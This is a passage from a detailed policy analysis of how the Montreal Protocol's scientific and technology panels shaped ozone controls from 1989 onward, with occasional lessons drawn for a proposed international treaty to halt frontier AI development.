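- Taking part has to serve members' private interests, but these must not be so strong or competitive that members spend their time seeking an advantage over one another.

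TEAP's results were worse when the third condition failed. When participants believed they could block further controls, the panel did not attract serious experts, and its reports were technically weak and easier to challenge. The condition also failed when members expected a judgement to bring large gains or losses to particular firms, and they then stopped sharing what they knew.

These contrasts within TEAP are better evidence for Parson's explanation than the contrast with 1979, because much besides the design of the panel had changed by 1989. Scientists had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, a treaty was in force, and a decade of research on substitutes had passed. The 1979 estimates may have been reasonable for industries under no pressure to look for alternatives. Within TEAP, the quality of the work varied with the members' incentives, while the institution stayed much the same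 from task to task.

If Parson is right, the order of events matters for a halt protocol. The ozone engineers gave candid advice after governments had bound their employers to a cut. AI companies that face no binding limit are closer to the position of the CFC industry in 1979, and have a strong incentive to describe restrictions as unworkable. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the firms that used CFCs, which understood the technology in detail but did not depend on selling the chemical. The engineers who know most about training frontier AI work for the companies that a halt would stop.

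### Industry influence and the conflict-of-interest rules

One objection to TEAP's reliance on industry is that people paid by interested companies help to determine how strict the rules should be. Parson distinguishes two dangers. Companies that want no change can capture a panel and use it to defend the status quo. Less visibly, members can tilt the findings towards their own employer's product.

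The organisers of the first technology panel dealt with the first danger by excluding the CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction. The decision was contentious. Experts from the producers were allowed to join in 1990, once the panel had completed its first assessment.

The organisers guarded against the second danger by choosing members who had conflicting interests and knew enough to expose each other's exaggerations. A maker of one substitute served alongside advocates of others. All the makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, but the firms that would have to buy the substitutes stood to lose if it went too fast.

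A balance like this cannot correct a bias that all the members share. Makers and buyers of a new refrigerant, for instance, might both have preferred to ignore its effect on the climate. The parties guarded against this in 1992, when they told TEAP in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13* to assess the warming effects of alternatives in its annual reports.

The 2012 terms of reference include formal rules on conflicts of interest. They define a conflict as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that in a reasonable person's opinion significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to do so. Every year members must disclose any potential conflicts and who pays for their participation. The interests to disclose include patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, as well as work on a government's policy positions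 for the protocol's meetings. Members must report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold details to protect commercial secrets or national security, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the topic.

Working for an affected company or holding a strong opinion does not disqualify anyone, because the panel is supposed to include people with a range of employers and opinions. Past interests count only if they could still reasonably affect the work. Possible future interests do not count, so a member who might apply for a job at a chemical company does not have a current interest, but one who has already applied does.

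If a conflict exists, the member may have to withdraw from decisions on the topic, or from both discussion and decisions. Most cases should be resolved through consultation, with help if necessary from an outside mediator or an advisory body drawn from the officers of the parties' meetings. If that fails, removing a TEAP member from a topic takes a three-quarters vote of the rest of the panel. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19, so five colleagues could block the removal. Dismissing a member from TEAP altogether takes only a two-thirds vote, although the dismissed member can appeal to the parties.

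The rules therefore depend mainly on disclosure and on the judgement of colleagues, many of whom also have industry ties. They would do little to prevent bias on a panel whose members all wanted the same outcome. Parson attributes TEAP's resistance to bias partly to professional norms and members' integrity, but more to the mix of interests in each working group.

### Urgent findings and the 2026 timetable

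Because four years between reports is a long time to wait for news of a serious problem, Decision IV/13 of 1992 encourages the panels to meet every year so that their co-chairs can tell the parties about "any significant developments which, in their opinion, deserve such notice". Later decisions, including the one that commissioned the 2026 reports, request such notices outright. The co-chairs decide what is significant and need no government's approval to raise it. However, Decision IV/13 does not let them call a special meeting, and the parties have no duty to respond.

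The parties can also ask for an update themselves. In 2025 they asked TEAP and the scientific panel to report on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements implied higher emissions than countries had declared. The panels presented their update in Kigali in November 2026, before either had delivered its full assessment. In response, the parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis.

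A full assessment moves much more slowly, as the schedule for the current scientific report shows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The parties set the topics |
| 2024 | The lead authors and review editors are in place |
| September to October 2025 | Outside scientists review the chapters |
| Late April 2026 | Outside scientists review the revised chapters |
| 1 June 2026 | Deadline for journals to have accepted every paper the report cites |
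| 20 to 24 July 2026 | Scientists settle the executive summary in Geneva |
| September 2026 | The executive summary goes to the secretariat |
| 31 December 2026 | The full report is due, as are those of the other two panels |
| 2027 | The parties consider the reports and a joint synthesis |

A government that wants to act on the reports in 2027 cannot wait for every stage of this process. If the parties meet in November again, the government will have to submit any proposed adjustment by about May, before the working group's usual mid-year session. If the parties adopt the adjustment and it takes effect as quickly as those of the 1990s did, it will bind countries from mid-2028. That would be about two years after the assessment's cutoff for new scientific papers and five years after the parties chose the questions.

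Such delays do limited harm when the chemicals stay in the air for decades and the parties have already restricted most of them. A halt protocol on the same timetable would rely on evidence about AI models that had long since been replaced. Its drafters would need to give interim warnings like those Decision IV/13 provides for much more force, perhaps by requiring the parties to meet within days of receiving one.

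## The first cycle, 1988 to 1990, from panel reports to new controls

The parties to the Montreal Protocol first used their review procedure between 1988 and 1990. Four expert panels reported in mid-1989, governments negotiated over the findings for about ten months, and in London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC consumption in industrial countries by 2000. Scientists, industry and governments had all moved towards a phase-out before the panels finished their work, so the reports may not have led to the decision, even though the order of events suggests they did.

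| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 to 18 October 1988 | A UNEP working group in The Hague sets up four panels |
| 2 to 5 May 1989 | The parties endorse the panels in Helsinki |
| 25 July 1989 | The panels' chairs complete a draft synthesis |
| 28 August to 5 September 1989 | A working group of the parties revises the draft in Nairobi and discusses new limits |
| 13 to 17 November 1989 | The group adopts the final synthesis and a set of proposals in Geneva |
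| 14 December 1989 | The proposals go to all parties |
| 8 to 14 March 1990 | The group combines the remaining proposals in one negotiating text |
| 27 to 29 June 1990 | The parties adopt adjustments and an amendment in London |
| 7 March 1991 | The adjustments enter into force |
| 10 August 1992 | The amendment enters into force |

UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, describes the steps between Nairobi and London in his *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1990). The treaty's six-month notice rule largely fixed the timetable, because a meeting in late June could consider only proposals sent out by late December.

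### Five options for chlorine

The panel chairs summarised their four reports in UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). By then scientists had the evidence of damage that negotiators had lacked in 1987. They had traced the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to industrial chlorine and bromine, and had found the same chemical processes over the Arctic. They had measured a 3 to 5% winter decline in ozone over the northern mid-latitudes since 1969. They also knew that the models behind the 1987 treaty had left out the reactions on icy clouds that cause the hole.

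To compare possible controls, the chairs projected chlorine loading to 2050 under five options, all of which treated halons the same way as CFCs.

| Option | Chlorine in 2050, parts per billion | Further ozone loss at high latitudes | Antarctic ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the 1987 limits | About 8 | 7 to 11% | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
| 2. End CFC use by 2000 | About 6 | 4 to 6% | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
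| 3. End CFC use and freeze methyl chloroform at its 1986 level | About 4.5 | Up to 4% | Similar to 1989 |
| 4. End the use of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 | Up to 3% | Unchanged |
| 5. Option 4, with fewer and less harmful chlorine-based substitutes | Just under 3 | Not modelled | Unchanged until after 2100 |

In 1989 the atmosphere held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine. The Antarctic ozone hole had appeared in the late 1970s, when the level was 1.5 to 2. None of the options would have returned chlorine to that range by 2050, and the chairs expected only option 5 ever to do so, some time after 2100. Chlorine would have doubled even with a complete end to CFC use, which went well beyond the existing treaty.

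The figures were based on several assumptions. Every country would take part, and demand for goods and services using CFCs would grow by 3% a year until 2050. Without controls, emissions of methyl chloroform would grow at the same rate. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and a raw material for CFCs, would not grow. The chairs conceded that this last assumption might be optimistic, because the amount of carbon tetrachloride in the air was rising by about 1% a year.

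The chairs also had to guess how far industry would turn to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These substitutes contain chlorine but break down sooner than CFCs, and so destroy less ozone. The final version of UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) assumes that HCFCs would take half of the market that CFCs would otherwise have had, or a fifth in option 5. The assumption of half may have been too pessimistic, since the technology panel expected HCFCs to take at most 30% of the CFC market of the time by 2000.

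The growth assumption explains why methyl chloroform made such a difference. Tonne for tonne, it destroys only 10 to 16% as much ozone as CFC-11, and it lasts 6.3 years in the air. But growth of 3% a year from 1986 to 2050 multiplies emissions by about 6.6 (1.03⁶⁴). Freezing emissions instead accounts for the drop from 6 to 4.5 parts per billion between options 2 and 3. The gap would have been much smaller if demand for the solvent had levelled off without controls, so the case for controlling it rested partly on a market forecast.

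### Why the technology finding mattered

The chlorine projections gave governments a reason to cut further, but did not show whether industry could do so. According to the technology panel, industry could reduce its use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000 and eliminate the rest within another five to ten years. Most of the remaining use would be in refrigeration equipment and car air conditioners designed for CFCs and still in service.

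The panel built this estimate from individual uses. Foam makers could cut their CFC use by 60 to 70% by 1993 and come close to zero by 1995. Electronics firms could stop using CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, by 2000. Makers of spray cans already had alternatives for almost everything except some medical products. The estimate assumed that HCFCs and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) would pass their safety tests, whose final results were still at least two years away.

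The two findings depended on each other, because chlorine would fall far enough only if the cuts were almost complete. An appendix to the revised synthesis tests what would happen if countries cut CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and HCFC-22 by different amounts in 2000, without using substitutes:

| Cut in 2000 | Chlorine in 2100, parts per billion | Year it falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|
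| 100% | 1.54 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2.27 | After 2150 |
| 80% | 3.00 | Never, or nearly so |

If the technology panel had been as cautious as the two American studies of 1979, closing the Antarctic hole would have looked impossible. But the technology panel's finding alone would have given governments little reason to cut more than the 50% they had already agreed, or to consider chemicals outside the treaty.

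The same appendix estimates how delaying the phase-out would affect atmospheric chlorine. With a complete phase-out in 1995, chlorine would fall to 2 parts per billion in 2049. A phase-out in 2000 would move that date to 2065, and one in 2005 would move it to 2081. Each five-year delay would postpone recovery by about 16 years and raise the peak by roughly half a part per billion. A government could use these figures to judge the effect of accepting a later deadline.

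The economic panel's conclusion was less precise. In UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989), the panel judged the benefits of cutting CFCs and halons to be "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, but difficult, if not impossible, to value in money. It based this judgment on the scale of the likely harm to health and a few national studies, without a global calculation. The panel expected the first half of the cut to cost little, but estimates for the rest varied widely.

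### How delegates changed the synthesis in Nairobi

At the Nairobi meeting, delegates from 29 parties considered the draft alongside representatives of 18 countries that had not joined, including China and India. Industry associations and environmental groups also attended. The delegates could revise the synthesis but not the panels' own reports. They went through it point by point, and a drafting group chaired by a Norwegian delegate produced a new version. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the session, the chairman, Victor Buxton of Canada, told them that any amendment had to stem from the panel reports.

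The version annexed to the Nairobi report differs from the July draft in several ways:

- The chlorine figures stayed the same, but the five options moved from the main text to an appendix and became "example scenarios". A note explained that they were derived from the panels' findings and did not summarise them directly.
- The feasible cut in CFCs by 2000 changed from 95 to 98% to "at least 95 per cent".
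- The draft had called a "virtual phase-out" of methyl chloroform and of carbon tetrachloride emissions feasible by 2000. The new version gave at least 90% for methyl chloroform and a complete phase-out for carbon tetrachloride.
- The draft had estimated that halon use could fall by 50 to 60% by 1997. The new version reported that the experts disagreed: most thought a complete phase-out possible by 2005, some put the limit at 60% within five years, and others considered any schedule premature.
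- The conclusions gained a passage on developing countries' lack of money and technical knowledge.

These changes softened the document but kept its main argument. The conclusions still described a phase-out of CFCs, halons, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride as a way to stabilise chlorine, although delegates added that other controls might also work. The final synthesis, adopted in November, kept the same chlorine figures. However, delegates had moved the options to an appendix, which made it harder for readers of the main text to see that ending CFC use alone would let chlorine double.

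The panels overstated one point in their conclusions, warning that almost any shortfall from a complete phase-out would effectively rule out reducing chlorine below its 1989 level. In their own appendix, chlorine still falls to 2.27 parts per billion after a 90% cut. That is well below the 1989 level of about 3, though probably not low enough to close the Antarctic hole.

Buxton had also chaired the technology panel, so he oversaw the estimate of what was feasible and then the talks about what to require. He was still chairing at a later session on the proposals, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*. TEAP's present membership rules would not allow this double role. In 1989 it probably helped the findings reach negotiators quickly but somewhat weakened the separation between expert advice and policy.

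### Tolba's proposals

Before the delegates met, Tolba set out his own proposals in UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989), dated 17 July. He urged governments to bring methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride into the treaty, cut all controlled chemicals by 95% by 2000 and eliminate them by 2005. He also proposed barring any substitute with an ozone-depleting potential above 0.02, or 2% of the effect of CFC-11. He argued that gaps in scientific knowledge should not be "an excuse to delay action".

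In his opening speech in Nairobi, Tolba proposed:

- ending production of the five CFCs by the end of the century, cutting consumption by 95% by the same date and ending it by 2005
- controlling other CFCs with an ozone-depleting potential above 0.1
- halving halon use by 1995 and setting a date for a complete phase-out
- adding methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the treaty, with a schedule for phasing them out.

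The dates for CFC consumption closely matched the technology panel's estimate. The list omitted the 0.02 limit on substitutes, which would have excluded HCFC-22, a refrigerant already on sale with a rating of 0.04 to 0.06. Tolba still called for careful limits on substitutes, but he formally recommended only that countries report data on HCFCs and HFCs.

Several delegations wanted to phase out CFCs faster than Tolba proposed. Many of them cited the Helsinki Declaration, a statement governments had made that May in favour of ending CFC use no later than 2000. Proposals on methyl chloroform ranged from stopping production in 1992 to waiting for further studies.

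### Developing countries' objections

Some delegations objected that they had not had time to study the original panel reports and could not tell whether the synthesis reflected them. They also pointed out that very few experts from developing countries had taken part, and said the economic panel had included only two.

The membership list supports them. Only two of the 25 members worked for national institutions in developing countries, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria. Another was a UNEP official based in Kenya. The panel met in Brussels, Washington and Tokyo. According to its report, UNEP and the chairmen repeatedly asked countries to send experts, and members tried to act on behalf of countries that could not take part. Two members came from the chemical industry, one from the German company Hoechst and one from the German industry association. The British company ICI and the Italian company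 Montefluos sent observers.

The complaint was that CFC substitutes were technically but not economically feasible. They would cost much more than CFCs, so companies could sell them only if governments discouraged or banned the older chemicals. Poor countries would bear a heavier burden in solving a problem they had not caused, and a faster phase-out would add to that burden.

The synthesis estimated that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so the objection about price was sound. But it did not refute the economic panel's conclusion, which compared costs and benefits for the world as a whole. The delegations were objecting mainly to how the costs would be shared, which the panel's global comparison could not settle.

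The scientific panel gave industrial countries a strong reason to help pay for developing countries' transition away from CFCs. Its members told the meeting that if developing countries used all the CFCs the treaty allowed them, their emissions would exceed the world total at the time. Delegates from some developing countries called that scenario extremely unrealistic. One delegation used the panel's scenarios to argue that a transition completed by about 2015 would have little effect on atmospheric chlorine.

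The appendix partly supports this claim. A 15-year lag for developing countries did not raise the peak. It did delay the fall to 2 parts per billion, by five years if those countries accounted for 10% of world use in 2000 and by ten years if they accounted for 20%. Both sides could argue from the same estimate, but it was a political judgement whether the effect was small.

The working group adopted the synthesis provisionally, and governments could still propose changes at later sessions. Developing countries obtained the larger concession in London, a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance.

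### What the parties decided in London

The parties adopted both sets of changes by consensus on 29 June 1990, and UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the texts. Four days earlier, a British minister had told Parliament what the European Community wanted (Hansard, 1990). The table compares that position and the technical findings in the final synthesis with the outcome for industrial countries.

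| Chemicals | Feasible by 2000, according to the synthesis | European Community position | London decision | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | Cut of at least 95% | 50% cut by 1991–92, 85% by 1995–96, phase-out by 1997 or at least before 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, phase-out from 2000 | Adjustment |
| Three halons | Experts disagreed | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 except for essential uses | 50% cut from 1995, phase-out from 2000 except for essential uses | Adjustment |
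| Carbon tetrachloride | Phase-out | 50% cut by 1991–92, phase-out by 2000 | 85% cut from 1995, phase-out from 2000 | Amendment |
| Methyl chloroform | Cut of at least 90% | 25% cut by 1994, 50% by 2000 | Freeze from 1993, 30% cut from 1995, 70% from 2000, phase-out from 2005 | Amendment |
| Ten other CFCs | No separate estimate | Not specified | 20% cut from 1993, 85% from 1997, phase-out from 2000 | Amendment |
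| 34 HCFCs | Essential as substitutes | Not specified | Data reporting, no limits | Amendment |

The London limits were closest to option 4, under which chlorine would be about 3.5 parts per billion in 2050. The later date for methyl chloroform hardly affects that comparison, because the gas has a lifetime of 6.3 years and less than 0.1% of what was in the air in 2005 would remain in 2050 (e^(−45/6.3)). Developing countries' extra ten years would slow the decline somewhat. The parties did not choose option 5, so by the panels' figures the London limits would not have closed the Antarctic ozone hole without later action on HCFCs.

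The division between adjustments and amendments mattered as much as the dates. The adjustments alone would have achieved roughly option 2, reducing the projected chlorine for 2050 from 8 to 6 parts per billion. Reducing it further to 3.5 required limits on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, which had to be added by an amendment that states then ratified. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on the slower procedure.

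The amendment could enter into force on 1 January 1992 if 20 parties had ratified it by then. Too few had, so it took effect that August, 17 months after the adjustments. Lawyers in Nairobi had discussed controlling carbon tetrachloride more quickly by adding it to the existing group of CFCs. They doubted that the treaty allowed this, and the parties controlled it through an amendment in London.

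A halt protocol could face the same difficulty. If its drafters defined frontier AI by a fixed list of techniques or types of model, and an assessment then found that the main danger came from something not on the list, the parties might have to amend the treaty and wait for ratifications. The drafters could avoid this by defining the dangerous capabilities broadly, but that would leave more room for dispute over whether a particular model was covered.

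The adjustment procedure can also loosen a limit. The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to cut CFCs by 20% from July 1993, but the London schedule dropped that step. For the 18 months until the end of 1994, these countries had to meet only the freeze at 1986 levels. The concession was small compared with a complete phase-out, but a government could have accepted it in exchange for stricter limits later.

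The amendment created the Multilateral Fund and recognised that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" financial help and the transfer of technology. A developing country that could not comply because this help was inadequate could notify the secretariat, and the parties would then have to consider its case. The Indian and Chinese representatives, whose countries had not yet joined, said they would recommend the revised treaty to their governments.

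### Did the reports cause the new limits?

The strongest reason to doubt that the panels triggered the new controls is that governments had chosen the main target before the panels finished. Opening the London meeting, Finland's environment minister, Kaj Bärlund, said the political agreement to strengthen the treaty was reached at the Helsinki meeting in May 1989. The economic panel held its last meeting at the end of that month, and the draft synthesis appeared in July. In Nairobi, the delegations pressing for a phase-out by 2000 cited the Helsinki Declaration. The technology panel's estimate allowed some CFC use to continue for another five to ten years.

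In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, the international review that linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, published its main findings. Later that month DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, pledged to stop producing the chemicals. The timing suggests that scientific evidence influenced the company. But the Ozone Trends Panel did its review before the parties to the treaty had set up their own panels.

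Producers of substitutes also had a commercial motive. By mid-1989 several large chemical companies were building plants for HCFCs and HFCs, which would have struggled to compete with cheap CFCs unless a binding phase-out removed the competition. The London decisions fit this explanation well, since the parties banned CFCs and set no limits on HCFCs. They also fit the technology panel's advice that HCFCs were essential for an early end to CFC use, so the outcome alone cannot show whether the commercial motive or the panel's advice mattered more.

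The parties went further than the technology panel's estimate for CFCs, stopped short of its estimate for methyl chloroform and set a date for halons on which the experts had not agreed. Some governments declared in London that they would end CFC use by 1997. The European Commission supported them and said it had accepted the slower timetable reluctantly. All of these governments had the same reports, so differences in the evidence cannot explain why they wanted different dates.

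By the time the panels reported, most industrial countries already wanted to end CFC use, and the largest producer had promised to stop making CFCs. The 1990 cycle is therefore weak evidence that an assessment can force a decision on reluctant governments. An AI halt protocol might have to work in harder conditions, where governments and companies still want to continue after an alarming finding.

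The reports made agreement easier by narrowing the argument over feasibility. The delegations that attacked the economic report in Nairobi accepted that industry could produce substitutes for CFCs, and concentrated on the price and who should pay. A fund could address those objections, but it would have been less useful if the parties had still been arguing over whether refrigerators could work without CFCs. The dispute over feasibility continued for halons, and some delegations wanted more information on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.

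The assessments also met the requirement for evidence in Article 2(9). Without them, the parties would have needed an amendment even to tighten the controls on CFCs. Governments that had made a political promise in Helsinki could use the reports to make it binding on every party, including those that might have been slow to ratify an amendment.

The reports probably had their greatest influence on which chemicals the treaty covered. The Helsinki Declaration set a date for ending CFC use, but for other chemicals it promised action only as soon as feasible. The panel chairs then showed that ending only CFC use would leave chlorine at about 6 parts per billion in 2050, and that also controlling two solvents could lower it to 3.5. A year later the parties had set phase-out dates for both solvents. For methyl chloroform, they went well beyond the 50% cut that the European Community had proposed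 that week. Some governments might have pressed for these limits anyway, but the projections gave them a specific reason to do so and a way to show other governments how much higher chlorine would be if the treaty left the solvents out.

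## Later rounds, and findings that did not change the controls

After London, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits at six more meetings. They tightened the limits at the first five and loosened one slightly at the sixth, in 2018. Other findings by the expert panels led to an exemption, a slow amendment, more research or no action.

The table measures the time from the release of a panel's report, or its executive summary, to the meeting that acted on it.

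| Meeting | Finding | Adjustment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Ozone over the mid-latitudes was thinning in spring and summer, not only in winter (1991 assessment) | CFCs to end in 1996 instead of 2000, and halons in 1994 instead of 2000 | About 13 months |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Ending most methyl bromide emissions in 2001 would cut the excess of chlorine and bromine over its 1980 level by 13%, summed over 50 years (1994 assessment) | First phase-out date for methyl bromide in industrial countries, 2010, and a lower cap on HCFCs | About 16 months |
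| Montreal, September 1997 | Most uses of methyl bromide had alternatives (TEAP, 1997) | Methyl bromide to end in 2005 in industrial countries and 2015 in developing ones | About 5 months, but 3 years after the 1994 assessment |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Chlorine in the lower atmosphere had started to fall, but bromine was still rising (1998 assessment) | Industrial countries to phase out the extra CFCs, halons and methyl bromide they could make for developing countries | About 18 months |
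| Montreal, September 2007 | Chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2049, five years later than previously estimated (2006 assessment) | Faster phase-out of HCFCs | About 13 months |
| Quito, November 2018 | A few small uses would still need HCFCs after 2020 (TEAP, 2018) | Existing HCFC allowance extended to those uses | Under a year |

When the parties acted on a full scientific assessment, they usually took 13 to 18 months. The treaty's notice rule accounts for at least six of those months.

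The Quito adjustment is the exception to the general tightening. From 2020, industrial countries could use new HCFCs only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, up to 0.5% of their baseline a year. TEAP found that some fire-fighting equipment, rocket engine manufacture and burn treatments still depended on HCFCs. At Quito, the parties extended the allowance to these uses without raising the 0.5% limit.

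### Copenhagen, 1992

Under the London limits, industrial countries had until 2000 to stop using CFCs. The next scientific assessment, whose summary appeared in October 1991, reported ozone loss over the mid-latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer. Earlier studies had found a clear loss there only in winter, when the sun is low and people spend less time outdoors. Satellite data showed a summer loss of roughly 3% a decade over northern mid-latitudes. The assessment also projected that chlorine in the stratosphere would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000 under the London limits. The technology panel judged that industrial countries could give up almost all the controlled chemicals by the mid-1990s.

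In early February 1992, NASA scientists announced record levels of chlorine monoxide over New England and eastern Canada, and warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. Eight days later President George H. W. Bush pledged to end US production of CFCs by the end of 1995, and the European Community adopted the same deadline in March. No Arctic hole appeared that spring, but by then the largest producers had committed to the deadline.

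The parties wrote that deadline into the treaty in November. They also moved the end of methyl chloroform use from 2005 to 1996 and the end of carbon tetrachloride use from 2000 to 1996. They could do this by adjustment because the London Amendment, which added both solvents to the treaty, had entered into force three months earlier.

According to the panels' 1989 synthesis, each five-year delay in a complete phase-out would postpone recovery by about 16 years. At that rate, recovery would come about 13 years sooner if every country phased out every chemical four years earlier. Chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked at 3.66 parts per billion in 1993, well below the 4.1 that scientists had projected. Methyl chloroform accounts for much of the early decline from that peak because it breaks down within a few years.

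Copenhagen is better evidence than London that an assessment can change what governments do. In 1989 most industrial countries had promised a phase-out before the panels reported, while in 1992 the American and European pledges came months after the assessment. But Bush's pledge also came only days after NASA's announcement about an aircraft campaign that was still under way. The assessment may have prepared governments for that announcement, or the announcement might have been enough to prompt the pledges without it.

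The parties also passed an amendment that added HCFCs and methyl bromide to the treaty. An interim assessment of methyl bromide had appeared just that June, and the parties agreed only to freeze its use in industrial countries from 1995. They capped HCFCs from 1996, set 2030 as the end date for industrial countries, and left the rules for developing countries to later meetings.

### The 2007 acceleration for HCFCs

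By 2006 HCFC use was growing quickly in developing countries, largely because of HCFC-22 in air conditioners. These countries faced no limit until 2016, when they would have to freeze consumption at the 2015 level. They could then stay at that level until a complete phase-out in 2040.

The 2006 scientific assessment put off the expected recovery over the mid-latitudes from 2044 to 2049. Higher projections for HCFC-22 were one reason, and larger amounts of CFCs remaining in old equipment were another. By March 2007 nine countries had submitted six proposals for a faster HCFC phase-out. The parties agreed on one that September:

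| | Previous schedule | Schedule agreed in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries, cut by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developing countries, baseline | 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, interim cuts | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries, phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

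Suppose a developing country used 100 tonnes of HCFCs a year in 2009 and 2010 and its demand was growing by 8% a year. The old schedule would have let it use about 4,090 tonnes from 2013 to 2039, and the new one allows about 1,160, a reduction of more than 70%. The old baseline also gave countries a reason to increase their use, since higher use in 2015 would have allowed higher use for the next 24 years. Moving the baseline to 2009 and 2010 left them little time to do so.

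Several conditions made this agreement possible. HCFCs were already in the treaty, so an adjustment was enough. Industrial countries were well into their own phase-out and had equipment that worked without HCFCs. The parties promised developing countries "stable and sufficient" funding. HCFC-22 is also a strong greenhouse gas, which gave governments a reason to act that had little to do with the new recovery date. The 2006 assessment supported the decision, but governments seem unlikely to have acted only because a recovery four decades away would be delayed by five years.

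The 2007 decision also required the parties to review the 2.5% servicing allowance in 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed in July 2025 to keep the allowance and saw no need for a formal decision. Like Article 6, the clause required a review but did not require any change to the controls.

### Methyl bromide and halons: the effect of exemptions

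The ban on methyl bromide took effect in industrial countries in 2005, along with exemptions for critical uses. The parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for that year, about 35% of what it had used in 1991.

Growers have most of the evidence on whether they could manage without methyl bromide, and an alternative that works in one soil or climate may fail in another. Critical-use exemptions delayed the ban but did not prevent it. The US allowance shrank to about 235 tonnes for 2016 and then ended.

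A separate exemption, for methyl bromide used in quarantine and pre-shipment, has lasted much longer. The treaty does not limit this use, which means fumigating traded goods such as grain and timber to kill pests. In July 2026, TEAP's methyl bromide committee told delegates that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of the chemical, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But the committee said the concentration in the air had stopped falling because fumigation continued unabated, even though effective and safer alternatives existed. Over the previous decade, New Zealand and China had sharply reduced their use, while India and Pakistan had greatly increased theirs.

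New Zealand's example suggests that much of the remaining use is avoidable, although the committee found fewer alternatives for quarantine than for pre-shipment. Quarantine treatment also protects farms and forests from foreign pests, so an importing country may think it riskier to give up the treatment than to keep it. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 requires parties only to report how much they use for these purposes.

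Technical findings can also create pressure for new exemptions. Industrial countries stopped producing halons in 1994, and aircraft makers have since relied on recycled halon-1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. TEAP's fire committee expects those stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the chemical for at least another 50 years. The most promising substitute for some uses may fall under new rules on persistent chemicals, and the industry will not invest in it until it knows whether those rules will apply. At the July meeting, India asked for a simpler process for requesting exemptions. The parties closed the item without a decision, but they may return to it in 2027.

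### HFCs: a harm outside the treaty's purpose

HFCs became a problem largely because the treaty succeeded in getting manufacturers to switch to them from CFCs and HCFCs. Many HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

When Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on HFCs in 2009, the main obstacle was the treaty's scope. India, China and Brazil argued that a treaty on ozone should not regulate gases that do not deplete ozone, and that HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, already covered HFCs, but it set binding targets only for industrial countries. Opponents also objected that substitutes cost more, and Gulf states doubted that air conditioners using them would work in extreme heat.

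The parties did not need a new scientific finding to resolve this, because hardly anyone disputed that HFCs warm the climate. China's position shifted after President Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs. India submitted its own proposal in 2015. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 then met the practical objections with different deadlines:

| Group | First step | Final limit |
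|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Some of the hottest countries can also claim a temporary exemption for certain air-conditioning equipment.

The amendment entered into force in January 2019. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). All but one party have ratified each earlier amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the tenth anniversary, dates the peak of world HFC production and consumption to 2023, 14 years after the first proposal. Almost all parties have met their first targets.

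The 2007 acceleration of the HCFC phase-out took six months from proposal to adoption, while the HFC limits took seven years. Both affected the same industries and many of the same governments. The main legal difference was that the treaty already covered HCFCs but not HFCs. A halt protocol with a narrow purpose could run into similar trouble. If it covered only the risk of losing control of AI, for example, a finding about AI-designed weapons would give opponents a reason to send the matter to another forum.

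### CFC-11 and HFC-23: limits without enough monitoring

Every country was supposed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, apart from exempt uses. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. Concentrations in the air were still falling, but more slowly than they would have without new production. The limit was already zero, so governments could not tighten it, and they did not know who was breaking it.

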